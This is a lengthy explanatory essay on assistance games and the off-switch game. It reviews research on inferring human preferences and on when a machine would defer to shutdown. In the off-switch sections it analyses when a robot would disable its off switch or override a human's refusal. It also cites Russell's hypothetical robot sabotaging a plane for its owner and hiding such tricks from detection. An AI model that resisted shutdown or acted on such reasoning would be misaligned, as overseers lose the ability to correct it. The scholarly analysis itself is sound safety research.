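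That ceiling applies to the hardest cases, so better results are possible on ordinary ones. I am more cautious about two of the conditions. Harriet has to follow her half of the method, and the machine has to see the reward after every round, whereas a real assistant usually has to guess how pleased someone is.

### How much a choice reveals

To learn from a choice, the machine needs to know how likely each choice would be if a person had certain preferences. The most common assumption is that people choose noisily:

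P(choice) is proportional to exp(β × utility of the choice)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is very large, the person almost always picks the best one, and when it is zero, the person picks at random.

Suppose Harriet picks A over B three times. On one hypothesis, A is worth 1 more to her than B, and on the other, B is worth 1 more than A. The machine initially gives each hypothesis a probability of 50 percent. With β = 1, Harriet would pick A with probability e / (e + 1), about 73 percent, under the first hypothesis and about 27 percent under the second. Each choice of A multiplies the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by e, about 2.7. Three choices multiply them by e³, about 20, which raises the probability of the first hypothesis to about 95 percent.

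With β = 0, she would pick A half the time whichever option she preferred, so the machine's probability for each hypothesis stays at 50 percent. With β = −1, she tends to pick the option she likes less, so after the same three choices the machine assigns about 95 percent probability to her preferring B.

A very high β also causes problems. In simulations of a robot learning to navigate, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot did best when it expected the human to be somewhat noisy. If it expected the human to act perfectly, many different rewards predicted the same route, so the human had no way to signal which reward was correct.

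### Separating wants from errors

The machine in this example was given β, but in practice a machine has to infer both what Harriet wants and how she errs. A Harriet who likes A and has β = 1 picks A 73 percent of the time, and so does a Harriet who likes B and has β = −1. Observing more choices would not distinguish the two. If the machine starts out assigning equal probability to the two values of β, the probability it assigns to her liking A stays at 50 percent. If it starts out assigning 99 percent probability to β = 1, the probability it assigns to her liking A can approach 99 percent but never exceed it.

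Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They divide a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. They give the machine a full description of what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help. Every reward function still fits, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and does whatever the person does. They also apply an earlier result to show that, if the machine has no other information, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

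A machine that prefers simple explanations could still choose an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behavior, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behavior itself. Some absurd explanations are hardly longer than that. The person might want nothing and just act this way, might be perfectly rational and want only to do exactly what they do, or might want the reverse and fail every time.

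Simplicity also cannot distinguish a sensible explanation from one that reverses the person's preferences. Putting a minus sign in front of both the true planner and the true reward leaves the behavior unchanged and makes the program barely longer, but a machine that adopted the negated explanation would work for the opposite of what the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only four tens would beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and judge from the odds that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he does.

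These proofs assume a reasonable programming language, in which a minus sign takes little room. I don't find this assumption troubling. They also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is *more* complex than the absurd ones. One of their reasons is that a sensible account must include the exact size of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

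The result qualifies Russell's third principle. Behavior can be the ultimate source of information about human preferences only if the machine already assumes something about how people turn wants into actions, and the machine can't learn that assumption from behavior alone.

### What to assume about people

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call *normative assumptions* about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Russell suggests in his book that people can make these judgments by using their own minds to simulate someone else's, without understanding how either works. He points out that machines lack this advantage.

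Assuming that β is above zero is enough to rule out the mirror-image explanation, in which a person has the opposite preferences and tends to choose against them. Few people would dispute this assumption, which is only that people tend to choose what is better for them. But the noisy-choice formula also treats mistakes as random, so that they average out over time, and many mistakes are systematic. If a man wants to quit smoking but lights twenty cigarettes a day, the longer a machine using this formula observes him, the higher the probability it will assign to his wanting to smoke.

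Researchers can instead write particular biases into the planner. Owain Evans and colleagues did this for short-sighted planning and for a kind of impatience that makes people reverse their decisions as a reward gets close, and inferred people's preferences at the same time. This can explain the smoker's behavior, but the method works only for biases the researchers have included. Another approach starts with a planner close to noisy rationality and adjusts it to fit what people do, which assumes that people are never very far from rational.

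A machine could also examine how a person reaches a decision, just as examining Alice's reasoning would reveal whether she was counting cards or watching Bob. But it would need to know what each process in the brain represents. Asking people to judge one another's mistakes is easier, but their judgments vary. Psychologists comparing Americans and Indians found that the two groups explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. Some people also change their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

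Behavior can still be evidence of preferences. Someone who buys milk every week very probably wants milk, under any reasonable assumptions. Inference is difficult when a plausible bias and a plausible wish would lead to the same choice, as with addiction, overwork and much of what people do online.

### Mistakes, plans, moods and tastes

Russell discusses several ways in which people's actions fail to reflect their preferences. When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo, he played moves that made his defeat certain. He wanted to win but could not see far enough ahead, so a machine has to know something about how people think before it can infer their preferences from their moves. The noisy-choice formula models this poorly. A champion almost never misses a win that takes one move but often misses one that takes thirty, so no single value of β fits both cases.

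People also cope with complexity by making plans inside plans. In the 2022 essay, Russell gives writing that essay as an example. He committed himself first to writing it, then to writing the introduction, and only then to particular words and keystrokes, rather than comparing every possible sequence of words. A machine that sees him press a key therefore needs to work out which plan he is in the middle of, and should not conclude that pressing the key was better than everything else he could have done at that moment. It also needs to allow for people often carrying on with a plan after a better one has turned up.

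Emotion also makes preferences harder to infer from behavior. A person who storms out of a meeting may regret it moments later, so leaving is weak evidence that they wanted to leave. But the anger itself may be good evidence of their preferences, since people seldom get angry about things they don't care about.

The basic assistance game assumes that the human knows θ from the start, which doesn't fit Russell's example of durian, a fruit he had never tasted. Suppose Harriet orders durian ice cream for the first time. If the machine assumes that she knows her own taste, and uses β = 1 and the same two hypotheses as before, it will be 73 percent sure that she likes durian better than her usual flavor. But a curious person would have ordered it either way, so the machine can learn almost nothing from this order and a lot from her next one. Russell mentions versions of the game in which people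 don't know their own preferences. There the machine has to keep track of both Harriet's tastes and her beliefs about them, and it may help her most by offering a spoonful to try.

### Evidence that people have left behind

A machine can learn about human preferences from what people have written, as well as from observing one person's behavior. Novels, letters and court cases are useful because, as Russell remarked in his TED talk, they are full of people doing things and other people getting upset about it. The reaction shows a reader that the act was unwelcome, even if the reader would never have guessed it from the act alone.

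The way people have arranged the world, such as putting a vase in the middle of a table, is also evidence of their preferences, but some arrangements can mislead a machine. Sleeping under a bridge doesn't show that a person prefers to sleep there, and a city's streets reflect the wishes of whoever had the power and money to build them. To interpret an arrangement correctly, the machine needs information about what else the people involved could have done.

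### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers tested assistance games on tiny problems with fewer than twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, 2025) used a much larger one. In its version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The grid has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten kinds of block, including air, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain a point whenever either one places or breaks a block correctly, and lose a point whenever either one does so incorrectly.

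Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns from the score alone. It failed because an assistant that doesn't know the goal mostly puts blocks in the wrong place early in training, so it learned to do next to nothing. After much tuning, the best version built 7 percent of the house. They scored that version only on the blocks it placed itself, which they warn could be dangerous because such an assistant may gain by stopping the person from building.

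AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which taught itself Go and chess by looking ahead through possible moves. Looking ahead is harder here because the person's next action and what will score points are both unknown. So a neural network learns to predict the person's next action and the kind of block at each position in the blueprint. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate sequences of actions before it acts. The assistant built about 27 percent of the house, and its simulated partner needed 158 placements and removals instead of 200.

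Training the assistant takes thousands of games, so it needs a simulated person to play with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared eight models of them. A model close to the noisy-choice formula was the worst at predicting what people did. It also finished 99 percent of a house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80 percent. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted people well but built too slowly, finishing 41 percent at best. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with some planning and finished 75 percent. Assistants trained with the two purely goal-driven models did worst.

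"AssistanceZero: Scalably Solving Assistance Games" also compares AssistanceZero with assistants trained the way companies train language models. One learned to predict what a builder would do next, much as a code-completion tool predicts what a programmer will type. Another got the same training, then learned to imitate a human expert who was helping people build. Each assistant worked with the same simulated person.

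| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts the builder | 2.3% | 240 |
| Also copies an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Finally, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the assistant that copied an expert, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert, in varying order. They didn't know which assistant they had. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the copying assistant's helpfulness 1.7, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when it built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

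The trial had only sixteen participants, but the gap between the two machines was large. The more serious limitation is that every participant had a blueprint and knew exactly what they wanted. The assistant had also trained on similar houses, and a mistake was just a block in the wrong place. The experiment shows that a machine can find one goal among an enormous number of possible goals. It doesn't test people who are unsure of their goal or who consistently choose badly, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result matters most in those cases.

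### Training on human ratings

In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues described reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as part of the dominant way to build assistants. In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still called it conventional. Like Russell's proposal, it gets information about preferences from people. But the person rating an answer does not take part in the task, and the model learns to produce whatever earns a good rating, including answers that fool the rater. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person actually wants, so the machine gains nothing by deceiving them.

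Ratings also tend to cover one answer at a time. A clarifying question usually looks worse than a confident answer, even if the question would have led to a better result three messages later. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this discourages models from asking questions and from remaining uncertain about what the user wants.

The Minecraft experiments didn't test training on ratings. That method normally assumes a single agent, and a rater would have had to say whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. So the results show that an assistance game beat prediction and imitation, the stages that come before training on ratings, but not that assistance games beat training on ratings itself.

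In one proposed setup for language models, one model plays a user with a written task, the assistant tries to find out what the task is, and another model judges at the end whether the assistant has accomplished it. This would reward the assistant for asking good questions. But the written task becomes the objective, and whoever writes it can leave things out, as with any objective. A judge that knows the task is harder to fool than a user who doesn't know what to check, but it can still make mistakes.

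### Assistance games in conversation

A person talking to a language model may want anything, so designers can't list the possible goals in advance. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proposed "open-universe" assistance games, in which the machine infers goals from dialogue and states them in ordinary language.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant of this kind. A language model suggests several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. For a possible question, REVOIR simulates the answers the user might give and calculates how much better it could act after hearing them. It asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the trouble to the user.

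In the example of Harriet's three choices, the machine is 95 percent sure that she wants A. If the right option is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, handing her A has an expected value of 0.95. Asking her first is worth 1 minus the bother of answering, so the machine should ask only if that bother is less than 0.05. If she can easily send back the wrong item, the machine has even less reason to ask, because she will need to do so only one time in twenty.

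Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelet for a user with unstated preferences, like one for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences. An assistant that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked.

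A second test, on ambiguous factual questions, also included ordinary language models that could reason at length before deciding whether to ask or answer. These models rarely asked for clarification, and generally asked less the more they reasoned. They seem to have used the extra reasoning to improve their answer to a question they might have misunderstood. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR was the only method in one comparison that needed less clarification in total.

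The users in these tests were language models, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead. Even so, it suggests where a machine might get the assumptions that behavior can't supply. REVOIR relied on a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing to judge what a person probably meant by their words, rather than on a preset value for β or a list of biases. Such a model has learned many of the assumptions people use to understand one another. It has presumably learned their misunderstandings too, and a designer can't easily inspect either.

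## Why uncertainty should make a machine defer, and when it does not

A machine that infers preferences from behavior will sometimes get them wrong, so people need to be able to stop it. Russell argues that a machine built on his principles will let them, even without a special rule requiring it. His argument rests on a theorem about a very small game. Critics and defenders accept the theorem but disagree about how much of its conclusion still holds when the game's assumptions fail.

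### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe one robot, one human and one possible action. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once, which covers disabling the off switch or getting around the human in any other way
- switch itself off
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can let it go ahead or switch the robot off

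Let U be the action's utility to the human, and let switching the robot off be worth 0. As in any assistance game, the human and the robot have the same payoff, which is the human's utility, but only the human knows U. The robot assigns a probability to each possible value of U.

The theorem assumes a rational human, one who allows the action whenever U is zero or more and stops it otherwise. Waiting is then never worse for the robot than either of its other options. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

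To see why, take the possible values of U one at a time. If U is 7, the human allows the action and waiting earns 7, as much as acting at once. If U is −7, she stops it and waiting earns 0, while acting would have cost her 7. Waiting therefore earns the larger of U and 0 in every case, and averaging over the cases can't reverse that:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give the size of the gain. It is the smaller of two quantities:

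- P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off
- P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], the harm it would risk by acting at once

This is closely related to a general result that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Someone who maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing, since they can ignore evidence that changes nothing. In the off-switch game, the free evidence is the human's answer, from which the robot learns whether U is above or below zero.

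The robot has a reason to defer only if it treats the human's decision to allow the action or press the switch as evidence of the action's value. If the human decided at random, allowing the action with probability p whatever its value, waiting would be worth p × E[U]. The robot could always do at least as well by either acting immediately or switching itself off.

The robot also has to be uncertain about U. A robot that is sure U is 10 gains nothing by waiting for a perfectly rational human, and it expects to lose by waiting if she might stop it by mistake. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to adjust a robot's utility function so that it would accept shutdown. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this could at best make the robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

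### Two hotel bookings

Russell gives a numerical example in *Human Compatible*. Robbie is considering an expensive hotel for Harriet and doesn't know how she would feel about the price. He thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once has an expected utility of 10, the midpoint of the range. If he asks first, she has a 60 percent chance of approving, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The gain of 8 comes from avoiding the booking in the 40 percent of cases where it would be worth −20 to her on average.

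The theorem still holds when Robbie is fairly confident. Suppose the range is −10 to 90, so he is 90 percent sure she wants the hotel. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. He should still ask, but asking now gains him only half a point.

The theorem assumes that answering Robbie's question doesn't reduce Harriet's utility. If it reduces her utility by even one point, Robbie should still ask in the first case, but in the second he should just book, because the gain from asking is too small to make up for the loss.

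Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a robot that serves many customers and gets a noisy hint of what each one wants. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the hints justified. More uncertainty than that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

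### When the human's answer may be wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized that a robot should not defer to everyone. It would be irresponsible for a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child a big red off switch. They therefore worked out what happens when the human makes mistakes. If the robot's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

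σ² × (how steeply the chance of approval rises with U, on average) − |μ| × (the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess)

The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human's approval depends strongly on the action's value. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if her overrides were random. The robot does better by waiting only if the first term is larger.

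The hotel example shows how quickly the balance can shift. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, supposes that with some small probability e Harriet's answer is the opposite of what she really prefers. She might misspeak, Robbie might mishear her, or she might be deceiving herself. Robbie has to do whatever he hears. In the first case, asking is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 30 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 18 − 26e

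If e is above about 31 percent, this is below the 10 he gets by booking at once. In the second case, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, which is less than booking at once is worth if e is above about 1.2 percent. So a more confident robot stops deferring at a lower rate of human error. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, Robbie would book without asking if he were confident enough.

Neth also shows that deferring is different from learning. Suppose e is 2 percent in the second case. Asking and obeying is then worth 39.68, less than booking at once. If Robbie could listen to Harriet and still do as he liked, asking would be worth 40, because he would book whatever she said. After hearing "no", he would be about 84 percent sure that she didn't want the hotel. But he believes that any dislike would be mild and that she might love the hotel if she has misspoken, so booking still has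 a positive expected utility. Robbie has a reason to listen under Good's theorem, but an off switch also requires him to obey.

The figure of 1.2 percent assumes that Harriet's error rate is constant, so that she is as likely to refuse a hotel worth 90 to her as one worth 1. Under the noisy-choice formula used to infer preferences, she errs mostly when little is at stake. With the same range of −10 to 90, the machine then does better to ask until she is wrong about 8 percent of the time. This is somewhat reassuring about slips and hasty answers, but much less so about self-deception, which may be worst where the stakes are highest.

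Neth accepts that Robbie is right not to defer to someone whose answers are unreliable, provided Robbie's prior is reasonable. With a strange prior, the same reasoning leads Robbie to dismiss a sincere refusal as a mistake. The off-switch game was attractive because designers did not have to specify the right objective, but specifying the right prior may be just as hard. Neth borrows an example from Russell's book, a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange. A robot that was confident enough in this plan and slightly doubted people's answers would carry it out without asking.

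Neth concedes that a robot might still defer almost every time, but argues that one failure could be irreversible and that misleading answers are common. The first point is weaker, because any safeguard can fail once.

### Decision rules that avoid information

Neth's other objection is that Robbie may prefer not to learn what Harriet thinks. Good's theorem applies to agents that maximize expected utility, but some philosophers consider other decision rules reasonable. Lara Buchak, for example, has defended rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes. One simple version starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well.

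Suppose the hotel is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to Harriet, and that her answer is wrong 20 percent of the time. If Robbie asks and obeys, there is a 40 percent chance of 10, a 10 percent chance of −10 and a 50 percent chance of 0. The expected utility is 3, so an ordinary maximizer would ask. Under the cautious rule, asking is worth

−10 + 0.9² × 10 + 0.4² × 10 = −0.3

Doing nothing is worth 0, so Robbie would rather not ask. Yet if he heard a "yes", he would book under the same rule, because the hotel would then be worth −10 + 0.8² × 20 = 2.8. He avoids asking because the answer might mislead him into a bad booking.

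In this example, Robbie errs on the side of doing nothing. If stopping were the risky option, as it might be halfway through a medical procedure, the same kind of rule could lead him to carry on without asking.

This objection depends on the one about misleading answers, because attitudes to risk matter only when the answer can mislead. If Harriet is never wrong and Robbie must obey her, waiting is at least as good as acting or stopping, whatever the hotel is worth. Robbie will then wait under any rule that avoids an option when another is at least as good in every case and better in some.

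Good's theorem also requires agents to be certain that they will revise their probabilities correctly when they get new evidence. Neth doubts that a real machine could be certain of this. Exact revision is computationally intractable in general, and an advanced machine may realize that its own reasoning could malfunction. Even the slightest doubt of this kind can make it rational to refuse free evidence in some situation.

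### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. This is least plausible for the powerful machines that people most want to be able to switch off, since such machines may have more sensors and think faster than people do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, removes this assumption. In its version, the human is perfectly rational, the robot loses nothing by asking, and both players want the same thing, but each sees only part of the situation.

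In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant has a piece of code for the job, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

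| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A person with version 1.0 expects to lose 1 by saying yes, so she says no. A person with version 2.0 expects to gain 2, so she says yes. The average payoff over the four combinations is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

The person and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The legacy code is worth 3 or −1. When the code is modern, the person says no to version 1.0, which yields 0, and yes to version 2.0, which yields 5. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, and Garber and colleagues show that this is the best they can do. The person can now also infer from being asked that the code is modern, because the assistant never asks about legacy code.

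The original theorem survives in a more general form. If the human knows everything the machine knows, the machine can always defer without any loss, even if neither of them knows the whole situation. If the machine knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. One might therefore expect that telling the human more would always make the machine defer more. Garber and colleagues disprove this with a second example, in which the computer has one of three versions and the code is of type A or type B:

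| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version, the assistant does best by always asking. She says no for either version beginning with 1 and yes for version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1.

If she can see the full version number and the assistant still always asks, the average payoff rises to 7/6, because she can now say yes on version 1.1. But the best plan is for the assistant to run type A code without asking and to ask only about type B, which raises the average to 4/3. She then knows that any code she is asked about is type B, so she can block it on version 1.0, where it would do the most damage, and allow it on the others. With more information, she does better even though the assistant asks her less often.

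If the machine can first tell the human everything it has seen, always deferring is optimal again. When communication is limited, however, more of it can make the machine defer less. In one construction, allowing the machine a single extra message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

In all these examples, the machine avoids its off switch because doing so gives the human a higher payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that this may still be a problem, because the payoff in the model may not capture everything people want. A designer who wants to keep an off switch for that reason can't rely on making the human better informed. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

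### A wrong prior, and nothing left to learn

So far, the robot has always considered the action's true value possible. Suppose instead that Harriet hates large hotels, so this one is worth −30 to her, but the designers forgot that anyone might feel this way. Robbie's prior runs from 10 to 90, so he gives no probability to the hotel being bad for her and gains nothing by asking. If he thinks there is even a slight chance of mishearing her, he will book without asking. If she shouts "no", he can only conclude that she made a mistake.

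*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs scenarios in which errors like this remove a machine's incentive to follow shutdown commands. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) Carey concludes that researchers should look for machines that obey such commands under weaker assumptions. For example, the programmers might only need to get one small, verified component right, rather than an entire prior over human preferences.

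In *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers the suggestion that a machine should let people shut it down because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. He objects that the machine would do better to observe people until it has learned whatever they know, after which it has no further reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a related limit of their model, in which the human's decision is the only source of information. If other sources were available, a robot might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

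The hotel example shows how a machine defers less as it learns. In each row below, Robbie's best estimate of the hotel's value is 10, but his certainty increases from row to row.

| What the hotel might be worth | Gain from asking | Human error at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to 30 | 1.25 | 10% |
| 0 to 20 | 0 | 0% |

Defenders of assistance games reply that a good assistant should stop deferring once it really knows what people want, because deference is a means of finding that out. If people want to stay in charge, the machine will have learned that too. They add that people would not want it to act on everything they shout in a rage. On this view, the critics are asking for something impossible, a rational agent that has seen all the evidence but behaves as if it hadn't.

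Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a machine can know someone's utility function without knowing all the facts. If the person knows of a danger the machine has missed, the machine still has a reason to listen.

A theorem gives the defenders some support. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists conditions under which a machine in an assistance game never keeps running when a vigilant human would ask it to stop:

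1. The machine knows the human's values from what it has observed.
2. It controls whether it shuts down.
3. The human never asks for a shutdown that isn't needed.
4. Apart from those values, the machine knows everything the human has observed.

The guarantee depends on the machine having learned people's values correctly, and doesn't require it to be uncertain about them. A machine that has learned those values completely and correctly is therefore safe under these conditions.

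The remaining dispute is over whether the machine will learn correctly. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the disagreement between Yudkowsky's institute and Russell's center, describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The AI is uncertain only about the color. It might ask people about that and defer to their answer, but no answer could teach it that people don't want the paperclips.

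Defenders can reply that designers should use a very broad prior, which rules out nothing that people might want. That would deal with the paperclips and Harriet's hotel, but not with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because a machine could observe everything people do and still give most of its probability to the wrong explanation. The machine would remain uncertain but have no reason to defer, because no human answer could resolve its uncertainty.

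Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes the goal as a machine that accepts that its whole formula for learning values from people might be wrong, in a way that "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over". Nobody has a precise account of what that would mean. Still, the critics are right that an off switch is most useful when the designers have made a mistake they don't know about, which is also when an incentive to defer derived from the machine's own prior is least reliable. But any other approach also needs some correct account of what people want, as the defenders rightly point out, unless it makes the machine obey regardless.

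### Options a person cannot compare

Two papers from 2025 study versions of the off-switch game in which the machine learns preferences from data. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human first sends the robot a list of her choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The robot estimates her utility function from the list. It can then use a new recipe, keep the old one, or propose the new one and let her decide.

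These results agree with the original theorem. If the human is rational, the robot never has a reason to avoid her supervision. If she makes mistakes, the robot defers only if it is uncertain about what she wants and deferring has the higher expected utility. When communication itself lowers utility, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human.

They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices, and compared four ways of estimating the utility function. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Robots using the other three methods, which also represented uncertainty, sometimes deferred. Those three methods gave similar results, although some were much cruder approximations than others.

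This partly answers Neth's worry about exact updating, because a machine that approximates exact updating badly can still defer much of the time, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. Benavoli and colleagues reply to the worry about misleading answers that their model has allowed for human error from the start. But the robot in that model defers to an error-prone human only when it expects to gain by deferring, as Neth said.

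Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon's second paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), considers people who cannot rank two options because they care about more than one thing. Suppose a customer service manager is comparing two ways of handling a complaint. The first is 4 points better on cost and 4 points worse on fairness to the customer. If a machine requires her to choose, she has to weigh cost against fairness. She chooses the first option if she gives cost more than half the weight, and the second if she gives it less than half. If her weighting varies a little around one half from day to day, so will her choice.

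A person who judges options on two counts can change her answers without making a mistake, and she always chooses an option that is better on both. But a machine that assumes she has a single utility function can explain her changing answers only as errors. She therefore looks unreliable even though she is rational, and a machine that is certain of its own estimate has no reason to defer to an unreliable person. Benavoli and colleagues argue that developers build this error into language models when they train them on human comparisons of two answers, because raters usually have to pick one.

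One proposal is to let people answer that they can't compare the options, and to have the machine estimate several utilities instead of one. The machine then rejects an option only if another is better under every estimated utility, or if the option isn't the best under any of them. With this change, deferring to a rational human is provably never an option the machine must reject.

This is weaker than the original result. With a single utility function, an uncertain robot facing a rational human had a positive reason to wait, whereas with several, waiting is permissible but acting at once may be too. For example, if the new plan is cheaper but less fair than the current one, the comparison does not rule out carrying it out without asking. Benavoli and colleagues treat the machine as undecided in such cases and have it take no action, but that is an extra rule that does not follow from the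 machine's incentives.

Benavoli and colleagues also propose a way to make a machine obey a shutdown command regardless of how valuable its unfinished tasks are. Designers could add a bonus for obeying, but valuable enough tasks can outweigh any finite bonus. For example, a bonus of 100 outweighs one unfinished task worth 60, but not two. Benavoli and colleagues would instead have the machine compare its options first by whether they obey the command, and use the value of the tasks only to break ties. They think it is more sensible to build in this priority than to have the machine learn it from people's choices, which may include too few examples of shutdown.

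Such a priority would be much closer to the small, verified component that Carey asked for than to Russell's original argument, because uncertainty would no longer be the machine's reason to obey. The designers would have to write the rule and make sure that stopping was safe. Switching off an aircraft's autopilot, for instance, is safe only if a qualified pilot can take over or the aircraft can reach a safe state without one.

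## Combining the preferences of many people

So far, Robbie has had to satisfy only Harriet's preferences. But most of what a capable machine does also affects other people, and Russell's first principle doesn't specify whose preferences the machine should satisfy when people's preferences conflict.

### A machine loyal to its owner

The simplest policy is for Robbie to serve Harriet and ignore everyone else. In *Human Compatible*, Harriet's twentieth anniversary dinner clashes with a meeting with the secretary-general, so Robbie arranges a computer malfunction to delay the secretary-general's plane. If Harriet cared about the other people on the plane, Robbie would have considered the trouble this caused them, since her preferences are his only objective. If she doesn't care, he has no reason to avoid interfering with planes or other people's bank accounts.

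Lawmakers could make Harriet or the manufacturer liable for whatever Robbie does, as they often do with owners of dogs that bite. Russell objects that Robbie would then take care not to get caught. Suppose the delay is worth 100 to Harriet and the penalty would cost her 1,000. If the authorities detect one such trick in five, the expected penalty is 200, and Robbie leaves the plane alone. If he can cut the chance of detection to one in a hundred, the expected penalty is 10, and he delays the plane.

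This argument assumes that hiding a trick is easier than uncovering it, which may not be true if the victims have capable machines too. But much of what a loyal Robbie would do is legal. He would cut in line at the supermarket, and walk past a man having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream didn't melt. Russell expects that legislators could not close loopholes as fast as such machines would find them. He thinks people leave most loopholes unused because they understand the purpose of the law or aren't ingenious enough to get around it.

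### Equal weight and the Somalia problem

Russell's default is the utilitarian view that a machine should give everyone's preferences equal weight. He illustrates a difficulty with this view, which he calls the Somalia problem, using a household robot named Robbie. When Harriet comes home hungry after a long day, Robbie tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, so he is leaving and she will have to make her own dinner. Robbie is right if everyone's preferences count equally. But nobody would pay for a robot that leaves at once, so nobody would build one, and the people in Somalia would get no help either.

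He suggests several solutions. Robbie could owe Harriet some extra loyalty, perhaps in proportion to what she paid for him. Society could compensate her when it wants his services. Robots could also coordinate so that they don't all go to Somalia at once, in which case Robbie might not have to go.

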